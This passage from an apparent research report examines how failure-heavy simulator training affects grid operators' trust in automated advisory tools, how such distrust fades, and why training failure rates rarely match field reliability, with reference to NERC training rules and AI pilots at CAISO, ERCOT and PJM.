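One experiment comes much closer to testing this. Forty people trained for three hours on a simulated process plant with automation that was either 100% or 50% reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They could choose how much of the work the system did, from six levels of automation. People who trained at 50% and then worked at 100% were in the situation that concerns instructors, because they had many failures in training and none afterward. They could have shown disuse by choosing to do more of the work by hand.

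Training did not strongly affect performance or how carefully people monitored the system. The system's reliability during the test mattered more. When reliability was low, people performed worse and felt less confident in themselves, and when it was high, they monitored the system too little. Most people chose a level of automation that handled most tasks but left the decisions to them, and they rarely switched.

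This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that failure-heavy training causes disuse, but it is not strong. Even if the experimenters compared all 20 people trained at each reliability, the difference had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the four combinations of training and test reliability had equal numbers of people, only ten people trained at 50% reliability and were tested at 100%. People also had strong preferences for particular levels of automation, and these varied widely, which would make a moderate effect of training harder to detect.

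Choosing a level of automation is also different from responding to an advisory. An operator might leave the system on its usual setting because changing it takes effort, and still reject a particular advisory that looks wrong. General suspicion could affect how operators respond to advisories without affecting which level of automation they choose.

In a flight simulation, Singh, a researcher at Banaras Hindu University, trained 120 people who were not pilots for 30 or 60 minutes with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. The experiment recorded hits, false alarms and reaction times as they looked for malfunctions. False alarms can reveal people who see faults in automation that is working. But a rise in false alarms would be only indirect evidence of disuse, because the participants had to detect malfunctions rather than decide whether to take advice.

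Recent experiments with drivers and AI tools are only partial substitutes. Ebinger and colleagues varied only the timing of the failures in their driving simulator. Anthis and colleagues varied the number of errors people saw before bidding for an AI tool, but their experiment was more like a brief introduction to a new tool than operator training. Participants did not have to supervise a plant or respond to an alarm.

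None of these experiments shows that training with failures caused disuse in trained operators. Participants had at most a few hours of practice, and those in the experiment on misses were engineering students. Professional operators know their plant much better and can often judge whether an advisory is right, which may keep them from distrusting the automation in general. But they also have less spare time for checks and more to lose from a needless intervention, and either could lead equally suspicious operators to refuse to use the automation.

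## Whether distrust learned in training fades in service

A course that leaves operators too suspicious of a tool does little harm if the suspicion fades within a week, but if it lasts, they may go on making needless checks or rejecting correct advisories for years. The evidence on whether it fades comes from students, drivers and online workers who began with a low opinion of an aid and then used one that was better than they expected.

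### Catching up with a better aid

In experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2022, students at the University of Western Australia classified vessels on a map. For each vessel, a student chose one of six types, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. The student also estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be correct. In the first experiment, the first 40 recommendations were 90% correct for one group and 60% correct for the other. The next 80 were 75% correct for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change.

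The group that began at 60% resembles trainees who see many failures and then work with a better tool. On average, students' estimates moved toward the aid's true reliability but lagged behind and never quite reached it. The estimates also depended heavily on the latest recommendation and dropped whenever it was wrong.

Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used data from 240 students in this experiment and two similar ones to compare eight models of how people form such estimates. The two that did best overall were versions of the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way toward each new outcome:

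new estimate = old estimate + a(outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose an operator finishes a course thinking the grid tool's diagnoses are right 60% of the time, and a is 0.05. One correct diagnosis raises the estimate to 62%, because 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.62. Each further correct diagnosis removes 5% of the remaining distance to 100%, so after n in a row the estimate is 1 − 0.40 × 0.95ⁿ. The estimate reaches 95% after 41 consecutive correct diagnoses.

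If the diagnoses are really right 98% of the time, the chance of 41 correct ones in a row is only 44%. Allowing for occasional errors, the estimate would reach 95% after about 50 diagnoses on average. How long that takes depends on how often the tool diagnoses a fault and on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Correct diagnoses in a row needed to go from 60% to 95% | Time needed at one diagnosis a week |
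|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 207 | about four years |
| 0.04 | 51 | about a year |
| 0.05 | 41 | about nine months |
| 0.35 | 5 | about five weeks |

The version of the delta rule that fitted best in seven of the eight experimental conditions has two learning rates. In it, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A large difference suggests that the aid has changed, which makes recent results a better guide than old ones. Across conditions, the average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. The rate of 0.05 in the example is a little faster than the typical slow rate.

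With two rates, an operator can lose confidence much faster than they gain it. The students whose aid started at 90% had, on average, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 31 percentage points. If an operator with these values starts with both estimates at 60% and every diagnosis is correct, the fast estimate exceeds the slow one by at most 30 points, so the operator keeps using the slow one, which needs 69 correct diagnoses to reach 95%. Two wrong diagnoses in a row would then cut the fast estimate to 42% but the slow one only to 89%, so the operator would switch to the fast one. A single correct diagnosis would bring the two within 31 points again, and the operator would return to the slow estimate, now at 90%.

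This example uses averages across people, and a slightly lower threshold would have let the operator switch to the fast estimate during the rise too. But it shows how an estimate can fall sharply after errors and still depend mostly on long experience.

Under the delta rule, a course also matters less with every output the operator sees afterwards. After 41 outputs at a rate of 0.05, the estimate from the course has a weight of 12% in the current one. A person who kept a strict count of successes and failures would instead give old and new outputs equal weight, but that model best described at most 9% of the students with clear results in any condition.

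Some students hardly seemed to learn. A model in which the estimate never changes best described between 7% and 47% of those with clear results, depending on the condition. Strickland and colleagues note that these students may not have been trying. They also suggest that operators might stop tracking an aid's performance when they are busy. If so, an operator could keep the estimate from the course through many correct advisories. Operators in a control room would probably learn more slowly than the students, who had no other task, saw the right answer every time and had to give an estimate after every vessel.

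### Low estimates without disuse

Even a lasting underestimate of an aid's reliability does not necessarily change what an operator does. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) followed participants in a simulated warehouse task for two days in one experiment and four days in another. Participants told that the 75% reliable aid was only 60% reliable still rated its reliability too low at the end of both experiments. Those told it was 90% reliable gave roughly accurate ratings after the first day.

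The groups' compliance and reliance hardly differed, though. People's use of the aid either stayed the same or increased as they gained experience.

Besides the misleading figure, a general tendency to underrate imperfect tools may have contributed to the low ratings. This tendency could have lowered the 90% group's ratings to the correct value while keeping the 60% group's ratings below it.

The cost threshold may explain why these beliefs had so little effect on behaviour. If acting on an alarm makes sense whenever it is more than 50% likely to be true, people should act whether they think it is 60% or 75% likely. Similarly, a grid operator who underestimates the precision of overload warnings by half should still act on every one.

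A survey of operators a month after a course might therefore find that they still underestimate the tool, even though they use it correctly. However, the people in the warehouse experiments only heard a number, and watching a tool fail repeatedly could affect behaviour in ways that hearing a low number does not.

### Trust that did not recover

The most discouraging results come from experiments in which people's trust in an aid did not rise as the aid improved. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked 98 people, most of them from a university's psychology participant pool, to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange. The colours were mixed 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds, so the automated recommendation could be very useful. For 53 participants, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%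 over 300 trials, in steps of ten percentage points. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%.

Trust declined in both groups. People whose aid improved reported less and less trust in it, even after it had become perfect.

However, the users never learned whether the aid's answers were right. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, suggests that users may have decided early that the recommendations were not worth considering. If so, they would have had little chance to notice the aid improving. But their accuracy rose along with the aid's, so they were probably still following some of its advice.

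In a second experiment, another 49 people used an aid that started out 70% reliable and became perfect by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should begin using automation only once it is reliable enough, and suggest about 70% as a target. This would be a reason not to show trainees a tool that fails more than 30% of the time.

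The evidence for a critical level near 70% is weak, though. During the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people in the earlier experiment had trusted their 50% aid. If people could not tell that the 70% aid was better, it is hard to see how the difference in reliability could have made their trust change differently over time. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the people in them may have differed.

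In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the colour task and measured use of the aid directly. The 80 online workers gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer, again without learning what was correct. When the aid disagreed with them, people whose aid was improving became slightly more likely to switch to its answer, and people whose aid was getting worse became slightly less likely. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Trust did not change in either group.

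This looks like use recovering while trust stays flat, but the rate of switching could also rise even if people's opinion of the aid did not change. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. As an aid improves, a larger share of the answers it contradicts will be wrong, and people may give those up more readily.

In the follow-up by Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, another 80 online workers learned the correct answer after every trial, which should have made changes in the aid's reliability obvious. Their trust still did not follow those changes. Those who started with the perfect aid reported more trust throughout, even though by the end their aid was right only half the time and the other group's was always right.

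Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised people's trust, because trust had fallen in both groups in the original experiment. But trust was also stable in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback, so feedback may not be the reason. The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test appears to treat each person's six blocks as if they came from different people. Still, the difference is the clearest sign that a bad start can depress trust even when people can see that the aid has improved.

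### The hot stove effect

Distrust can also persist because it keeps people from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People avoid what has gone badly, so if something at first seems worse than it is, they stop trying it and never find out that they were wrong. Experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates, because people keep trying what seems good and soon discover the mistake.

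Operators who learn faster from each outcome are more likely to abandon a reliable tool after a bad recommendation. Suppose an operator follows a tool's recommended actions only while thinking them at least 50% likely to be right, and finds out whether one was right only by following it. An operator who starts at 60% and learns at a rate of 0.35 drops to 39% after one bad recommendation and never follows another. An operator who starts at 60% but learns at a rate of 0.05 drops only to 57%, keeps following the recommendations and sees that most are good. Denrell and March concluded more generally that slower learning protects people from rejecting good options too early but also makes them stay longer with bad ones.

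This can happen even when people still use a tool sometimes. Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to people who use an option less often, rather than never, when they think poorly of it. An operator who accepts one recommendation in five can still learn about the tool, but gets much less evidence to correct a low estimate of it than they would to correct a high one.

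The trap depends on the outcome staying hidden after a refusal, but an operator who ignores an overload warning can usually see whether the line overloads. About one ignored warning in five will turn out to be true, so an operator who thought that almost none were would soon learn otherwise, though each true warning ignored would cost $980,000. Complying with a warning hides the outcome, because after a redispatch the line stays within its limit whether or not the warning was true. An operator who always complies may therefore never learn how precise the warnings are.

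Recommended actions are more likely to produce a hot stove effect. An operator who rejects the tool's redispatch and designs another sees only how their own plan turned out. If it works, they won't see that the tool's plan would have cost half as much. A repair crew that opens the transformer may find that a rejected diagnosis was right, but the operator will learn this only if someone tells them.

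Operators who check advisories before deciding avoid the trap, because they learn whether the tool was right even if they expected it to be wrong. Excessive checking may therefore fade on its own, since an operator who recalculates the line flows when the tool has issued no advisory, and keeps finding no overload, gathers evidence that the checks are unnecessary.

Other people can also interrupt the cycle of distrust and disuse. The online overview *Hot Stove Effect* notes that friends and bosses lead people to try things they would otherwise avoid. In a control room, a shift supervisor who requires operators to consider every recommendation, or a colleague who uses the tool successfully at the next desk, could have the same influence.

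### Drivers who expected problems that never came

The strongest evidence that distrust fades comes from *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. One group read an accurate description of the system, another read one that left out its real problems, and a third read one that added problems that never occurred.

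The drivers who expected the extra problems started with less trust, but their trust grew steadily over the three drives, as it did among drivers given the accurate description. Trust fell throughout among drivers whose description had left out the real problems. On this evidence, an overly pessimistic description does less lasting harm than an overly optimistic one.

These drivers also tended to drop the imaginary problems from their understanding of the system, and by the second drive they were already less alert to situations in which the problems might have occurred. This was harmless because the problems were not real, but in a second study, in which 15 people drove a real car ten times over two months, drivers also tended to forget real limitations that they did not encounter. If operators are similar, they may forget what the course taught them about a tool's rare failures during the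 same uneventful months in which they regain their trust in it.

Shorter experiments also show trust recovering. In *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), trust returned during a single simulated drive after a malfunction, as long as the car made no more errors. In the process-plant experiment, the trust differences had disappeared after a week's delay, but this is weaker evidence because the aid failed again during that test.

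### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different things over different periods:

| Task | Reason for low expectations | Period of later use | Belief or trust | Use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying vessels | Aid was 60% reliable at first | 80 vessels | Estimates rose toward the true figure | Partly matched the estimates |
| Simulated warehouse | People heard that the aid was 60% reliable | Two or four days | Estimates stayed too low | Similar to other groups |
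| Cruise control | People read about problems that never occurred | Three drives in six weeks | Trust grew | Not measured |
| Judging colours without feedback | Aid was 50% reliable at first | 250 trials | Trust fell in one experiment and stayed flat in another | Rose slightly, where measured |
| Judging colours with feedback | Aid was 50% reliable at first | 250 trials | Trust stayed flat | Not measured directly |

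Length of use explains part of the disagreement. Low estimates of reliability persisted over four days in the warehouse, while drivers' initially low trust rose over six weeks. But the drivers had also read about specific problems, and they could notice when one did not occur. A statement that an aid is 60% reliable is harder to disprove, because a person has to keep count to discover that it is actually 75% reliable.

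More trials alone are not enough to restore trust. The people judging colours without feedback had 250 trials after the first block and their trust did not recover, whereas the students classifying vessels, who saw every outcome, revised their estimates within 80 trials. This suggests that people need to know whether the advice was right, though Holland and Neyedli's result shows that trust may not recover even when they do.

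That exception may come from how the researchers measured trust. The students classifying vessels estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct right after seeing how the last one had turned out. Holland and Neyedli's participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" once every ten trials. A person could answer that from a general impression formed in the first few minutes, even after noticing that the aid had improved. The aid also improved in small steps, which are easier to overlook than the sudden change when an operator leaves a failure-heavy course and starts working with a reliable tool.

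The evidence for lasting disuse is weaker than the evidence for lasting distrust. Where researchers measured use, it either hardly differed between groups or rose as the aid improved. But people in these experiments received advice on every trial or throughout a session, and they had no strong reason to avoid it. An operator who can switch a tool off, or who has watched it black out a simulated town, has more opportunity or reason to avoid it, and so may never learn that it is reliable.

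How much distrust fades probably depends more on how many outcomes operators see than on the time since training. Suppose an operator leaves training convinced that an overload is present 2% of the times the grid tool raises no alarm, and so checks the line each time. At a learning rate of 0.05, about 58 uneventful checks would lower that estimate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. If the tool examines the line every five minutes, those checks take about five hours. An operator who distrusts the tool's diagnoses, and sees the outcome of only one a week, could stay too suspicious for most of a year.

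## Why training failure rates rarely match field reliability

Instructors can seldom make a tool fail at the same rate in the simulator as in service, though operators would have little distrust to unlearn if they could. Trainees need to see at least one failure, and preferably several of different kinds, to practise handling them. They also need a large, representative sample of the tool's outputs to learn how often it fails, and if the tool is reliable, nearly all of those outputs will be correct. A course lasting a few days can't provide both the failures and the representative sample.

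### A course with 40 advisories

Suppose a course has time for 40 advisories, and the instructor draws them at random from the tool's service record. If the tool's field reliability is 99%, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If its reliability is 99.9%, the chance is 96%. In either case, most trainees would finish the course without seeing the tool fail.

The instructor can stage a failure instead, but a single failure in 40 advisories is already a training failure rate of 2.5%:

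| Field reliability | Chance that 40 random advisories include no failure | One staged failure, compared with the real rate | Four staged failures, compared with the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | half | 2 times |
| 99% | 67% | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 99.9% | 96% | 25 times | 100 times |

If a tool is 95% reliable, two failures in 40 training cases match its failure rate in the field and still give operators some practice handling them. The mismatch between training and field rates grows as tools become more reliable.

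Giving each trainee a separate random draw of 40 advisories doesn't solve the problem. At 99% reliability, about 67 out of 100 trainees would see no failures, 27 would see one and 6 would see two or more. The average for the class would be right, but no trainee would see a failure rate of 1%, because a single failure in 40 advisories is a rate of 2.5%.

Instructors also want to show different kinds of failure. One false alarm, one misdiagnosis and one bad recommendation make up 7.5% of the course's advisories, which is 75 times the real failure rate of a tool that is 99.9% reliable. At the real rate, trainees would have to work through 4,000 advisories, on average, to see four failures. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours in the simulator, or 25 weeks of full-time training.

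The instructor therefore has to show either no failures or too many. Operators who see none in training may overlook the first real one. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, eight of the ten students who had only heard that the aid might fail overlooked the first fault it missed. Showing too many failures could make operators reject correct advisories, just as people trained on too many phishing emails flagged more genuine emails as phishing.

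A multiple such as 25 can exaggerate the distortion. A trainee who saw one failure in 40 and took that as the real rate would still think the tool was right 97.5% of the time and would seldom have reason to reject its advice outright. Needless checking is the more likely harm, as it was with the grid tool's silences.

### What the rules require of grid operators

The training standard for grid operators in the United States and parts of Canada is *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005). It comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules that grid companies must follow. US federal regulators approved the second version, PER-005-2, in June 2014, and New Brunswick's energy regulator (NBEUB) still listed it in its register, *Reliability Standards*, in 2026. The new version extended the training rules to some staff of transmission owners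 and generator operators, and to people who support real-time operations, according to the federal order, *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

PER-005-2 requires companies to take a "systematic approach" to training. Each company must list the real-time tasks that affect the grid's reliability, design and deliver training based on that list, and evaluate the programme every year. It must also verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task. When the company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it.

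The simulator requirement is narrower. Companies must use simulation for emergency training if they control facilities with an interconnection reliability operating limit, a limit whose violation could start a cascade of outages, or if they have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with such violations. NERC no longer requires a minimum of 32 hours of emergency training, because it expects each company to establish through its own analysis how many hours its operators need.

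The standard does not address how often automated tools fail, either in service or in the simulator. It requires the simulation to replicate "the operational behavior of the BES" (the bulk electric system, or high-voltage grid), but not the behaviour of the software that advises operators about the grid. A company could therefore set any failure rate for its simulated tools and still comply.

The required verification could also fail to detect disuse. In a sample task from NERC's guidance, a limit violation occurs on the transmission system and the operator must follow the correct procedure to bring the loading back within normal limits. An operator who ignored every advisory and worked out the solution by hand could pass.

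Still, the systematic approach lets companies do better. A company could put "responding to the tool's overload warnings" on its task list, and would then have to teach that task and verify that operators can do it. Introducing a new tool might also count as changing a task, which would start the six-month period. A software update that changed the tool's error rate but not the operator's procedure probably wouldn't count.

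### Emergencies distort the rates too

Emergency training changes how reliable a tool appears even when nobody stages a tool failure. In the earlier grid example, an overload is developing in only 1 case out of 200. Suppose a simulator presents 40 cases, half of them with a real overload, and exactly reproduces the invented tool's 95% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate. On average, trainees will see 19 true alarms, 1 miss and 0.4 false alarms.

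| | In the emergency course | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are true | 98% | 19% |
| How often the tool's silence is wrong | about once in 21 cases | about once in 3,900 cases |

The course makes the tool's alarms look much more precise than they are and its silences much less trustworthy. The instructor would have to include about 80 false alarms with those 19 true ones to match the tool's real precision. Even a course in which half the alarms were false would overstate it.

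Operators who believed what they saw on the emergency course would tend to comply with alarms, which is the right response given the costs in the earlier example. On real shifts, however, the many false alarms would surprise them, and they would tend to recalculate line flows whenever the tool was silent. An instructor who counted only staged failures would not expect either problem.

### AI tools for grid control rooms

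An instructor has to know a tool's field reliability before matching it in training. Published reliability figures are scarce for the AI tools now being developed for control rooms, partly because many are still pilots or prototypes.

The systems most similar to the invented grid tool come from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents eGridGPT, which combines a language model with grid simulations to give operators recommendations, and a related alarm tool called SEA-IT. In one illustration, an operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. It reports that measurements from several substations have stopped, transmission lines are overloading and the grid's frequency is falling. For each problem, it proposes an action, such as a redispatch, which the operator can accept or decline.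 It also forecasts higher demand in two hours, warns that a grid emergency is possible and supplies the relevant procedure.

The forecast's 95% probability is the estimated chance that demand will rise, not the share of such forecasts that have been right. Kroposki gives no error rates for either tool and asks near the end how to validate AI's performance and make sure it is trustworthy.

Grid companies have started with less urgent work. In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, began piloting a language-model tool called Genie. It looks for anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance and recommends next steps. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan stress that Genie only advises and that operators make the final decision. They mention performance targets but don't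 specify them. GovTech reports that CAISO will set its own criteria for success and that the vendor called the results so far "very promising", but an instructor can't derive a failure rate from that description.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, already uses machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT lists language models that recommend actions to operators in an emergency among potential uses. It also notes that power system experts can be hesitant to trust recommendations from models whose reasoning they cannot follow. Some operators may therefore have doubts about automation before training begins.

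PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, already uses AI to review applications from new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists outage planning, forecasting and operator training among further uses, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid and says the operator's discretion matters more than ever. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI to support operators as they work, so more real-time tools are likely to follow.

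### How long it takes to establish a failure rate

A company could measure a tool's reliability by counting its errors in service, but for a very reliable tool this takes a long time. Suppose the tool has given n outputs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and failures are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

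(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 outputs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a tool's failure rate is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct outputs in a row, or about 4,700 outputs if one is wrong.

By the same rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 7% after 40 correct advisories in a row. Even a perfectly representative short course could not establish that a tool is 99% reliable, so trainees would have to learn the figure in another way.

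The time needed to produce 3,000 outputs depends on the tool. A tool that gives ten advisories a day needs 300 days, and one that diagnoses a single fault a week needs 58 years. Kroposki mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, at which rate a tool that interprets alarms could produce 3,000 outputs in three hours. But those outputs could amount to only a handful of real tests, because the alarms from one storm are not independent. They may all come from a few damaged lines, and a tool that interprets those lines correctly will be right hundreds of times for the same reason.

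Measuring field reliability also requires finding out whether each output was correct. When operators redispatch generation in response to an overload warning, they can't tell whether the overload would have happened, so the warnings they act on are the hardest to score. Misses can also stay hidden, as with ERCOT's existing rule-based system for finding errors in market prices, which could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. A company that assumed in the meantime that the system was correct whenever it flagged nothing would overestimate the system's reliability.

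The bound is also only an upper limit. A tool with 300 correct outputs and no failures might fail 1% of the time or 0.01%. An instructor who stages one failure in a course of 40 advisories could not tell whether the training failure rate was 2.5 times the real rate or 250 times.

### One tool with several failure rates

Even a well-measured average failure rate can be the wrong one for training to match, because a tool's reliability may depend on the conditions. Suppose a tool's diagnoses are wrong 0.5% of the time on ordinary days but 10% of the time in storms, when damaged equipment stops sending measurements. If one diagnosis in 20 occurs during a storm, the tool is wrong about 1% of the time overall. A course about storms that included four wrong diagnoses in 40 would match the storm rate, even though its failure rate would be ten times the overall one. It would mislead operators only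 if they expected the same rate on ordinary days, when it would be 20 times too high.

Real tools may need similar distinctions. ERCOT uses an additional deep-learning model to forecast battery charge and flexible demand in some extreme weather. It also suggests that machine learning could identify weather in which operators should expect larger errors in forecasts of demand and renewable output.

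Reliability can also change when engineers update the software. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid is changing, sometimes very quickly. If a tool gives ten advisories a day and engineers update it every three months, each version produces only about 900 outputs. Even if all 900 are correct, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is about 0.3%. The company can reach 3,000 outputs only by combining several versions, which assumes that the updates didn't change the failure rate. If the simulator keeps staging a misdiagnosis that engineers have since fixed, operators may learn to distrust a diagnosis that has become reliable.

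A single figure can hide a lot, as a teaching example shows. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the Texas grid-reliability organisation Texas RE, Dziho (2026) describes a model that predicts which points on a small distribution network are likely to have abnormal voltage. Texas RE does not use the model in practice. Across 45 results, the model caught 16 risky points, missed 5, classified 22 normal points correctly and raised 2 false alarms.

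| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs that were correct | 38 of 45 | 84% |
| Alarms that were true (precision) | 16 of 18 | 89% |
| Silences that were correct | 22 of 27 | 81% |
| Risky points that the model caught | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Normal points that caused a false alarm | 2 of 24 | 8% |

An instructor who knew only that the model was 84% accurate might design training in which 16% of its alarms are false and 16% of the points it doesn't flag are risky. On these results, that would be too many false alarms and slightly too few misses. The sample is also small, and five misses in 21 risky points are compatible with a true miss rate from about 8% to 47%.

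Nearly half of the 45 points were at risk. If only 1 in 200 were at risk, as with the grid tool's overloads, the model's precision would fall from 89% to about 4%. Among other limits, Dziho notes that the model learned from one snapshot of the network and that the example had no contingency scenarios, such as the loss of a line. An emergency course would probably include such scenarios.

When a tool performs several functions, it is harder to define a single failure. A reply like the one from SEA-IT can contain an alert, a diagnosis, a recommended action and a forecast. If each part is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole reply is right about 96% of the time, and an operator should expect about 1.6 wrong parts in 40 replies. A course with one wrong part in 40 replies would therefore show slightly too few failures. An instructor who compared one failure in 40 with the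 1% error rate of a single part would instead conclude that the course showed too many.

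## Teaching failures without teaching a false failure rate

When a course has to show failures more often than they occur in real use, instructors can still try to keep trainees from mistaking its failure rate for the real one. They can state the real rate, explain why the tool failed, show how likely each alert is to be true, add long runs of correct advisories, and keep reporting outcomes after operators return to work. The experiments on these remedies mostly used students and other volunteers on simple tasks, and few began with anything like a failure-heavy course.

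A remedy has to do more than make people answer more alarms. In *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect* (1995), Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tested two ways of raising response rates. But the response rate is a fair test of a remedy only when people have no information besides the alarm. Operators who already recognise most true alarms could raise their response rate by answering more false ones.

### Stating the real rate

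The easiest remedy is for the instructor to tell trainees that the failures were chosen for practice and that about 2% of the tool's diagnoses are wrong in normal use. This gives trainees an initial estimate of the tool's error rate and a reason not to count the staged failures towards it.

Telling people how many errors an aid made can improve their opinion of it, even after they have used it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, describe a 2002 experiment in which participants used an aid to search 200 pictures for a camouflaged soldier. The half who were then told the aid's total number of errors rated it more favourably than the other half. People seem to remember errors as more frequent than they were, and a count corrects this. The correction may be incomplete, though. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that people who had been told an aid's true reliability still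 underestimated it.

Du and colleagues' own experiment happened to include a short practice session with many automation failures. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for threats in photographs from drones. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so an automated detector told them when a photograph seemed to contain a threat. During practice, they did eight trials of the combined task, and the detector was wrong in four. The experimenters told the students that this detector was only an illustration, then gave them the true accuracy of the one they would use, which was 74% in one block and 90% in another.

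When the detector was silent, students who received the most useful kind of figure skipped checking 84% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. A 50% failure rate in training had evidently not convinced them that they had to watch everything themselves. But the practice was very short, the students had feedback after every trial, and no group practised with a reliable detector for comparison.

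Whether people still believe a stated reliability figure after contrary experience probably depends on when they hear it. Suppose trainees hear that the tool is 98% reliable, then see 40 advisories, half of them wrong, and treat these like any other experience. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, their estimate of the tool's reliability ends at about 56%. The instructor's figure would have little effect on their estimate by the end of the course, which is a good reason to repeat it after the last staged failure.

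Once operators return to a reliable tool, their experience with it can also help the instructor. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, compared people who received figures about an aid in advance with people who received none. The figures made people adjust their behaviour only slightly faster, because people learned from the outcome of each trial anyway. Outcomes in a control room are fewer and often hidden, so operators may rely more on a figure and have less experience to support it.

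Operators could also believe the figure but not act on it if they judge new advisories by the failures they remember, as in the memory model of phishing decisions.

### Explaining why the tool fails

Explaining why automation can err can help trainees keep trusting it after they see it fail. In three studies by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students at Cameron University searched pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the automated aid at first, but after watching it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Some research on public warnings similarly suggests that people who understand the reason for a false alarm may remain willing to take protective action next time.

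However, the explanation raised trust and use of the aid even when the aid did not deserve it. It seems to have made people more willing to rely on the aid without making them better at judging when it deserved their trust. A course that made operators too suspicious could use such an explanation to raise their trust, but might raise it too far.

Recent work on AI advice shows that explanations can fail to help people tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used AI advice to predict incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, and some also saw an analysis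 written by a language model. The analysis had no significant effect on how often they rejected correct advice or accepted wrong advice. These explanations concerned individual recommendations, whereas an instructor can explain a whole class of failures, but the results are still a reason not to assume that any explanation will help.

A more useful explanation would tell operators when to doubt the tool. In the earlier example, the tool's diagnoses are wrong 0.5% of the time on ordinary days and 10% of the time in storms, and one diagnosis in 20 is made during a storm. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 50 are made in storms and about 5 of those are wrong. Two operators who each have time to check 50 diagnoses are equally suspicious in the sense that they check equally often. The one who checks the storm diagnoses will find about five errors, but the one who checks 50 at random will find only half an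 error on average.

The 2008 spacecraft experiments suggest that people can confine their doubt to one function of a tool. It is less certain whether they can confine it to particular conditions. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) in which participants steered, managed fuel and monitored automation that was supposed to correct abnormal gauges. The experimenters told them that the automation's reliability depended on the context, and was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They showed no evident gain in trust or performance over participants in an earlier study who were not told this.

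That comparison is across two studies, so it is weak evidence against the remedy. The wording may also have been too vague to act on. Knowing that a tool does worse in some contexts helps only if an operator can recognise those contexts in time and knows what to check.

In the simulator, an instructor could explain that the grid tool wrongly diagnosed a failure in the healthy transformer because a voltage sensor had stopped sending new readings. The next scenario could show the same diagnosis with a working sensor and a transformer that had failed. Trainees who saw only the first scenario might learn to distrust all of the tool's transformer diagnoses. Seeing both might teach them that the diagnosis's accuracy depends on the sensor, much as detailed feedback helped people tell phishing emails from genuine ones.

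### Showing how likely each alert is to be true

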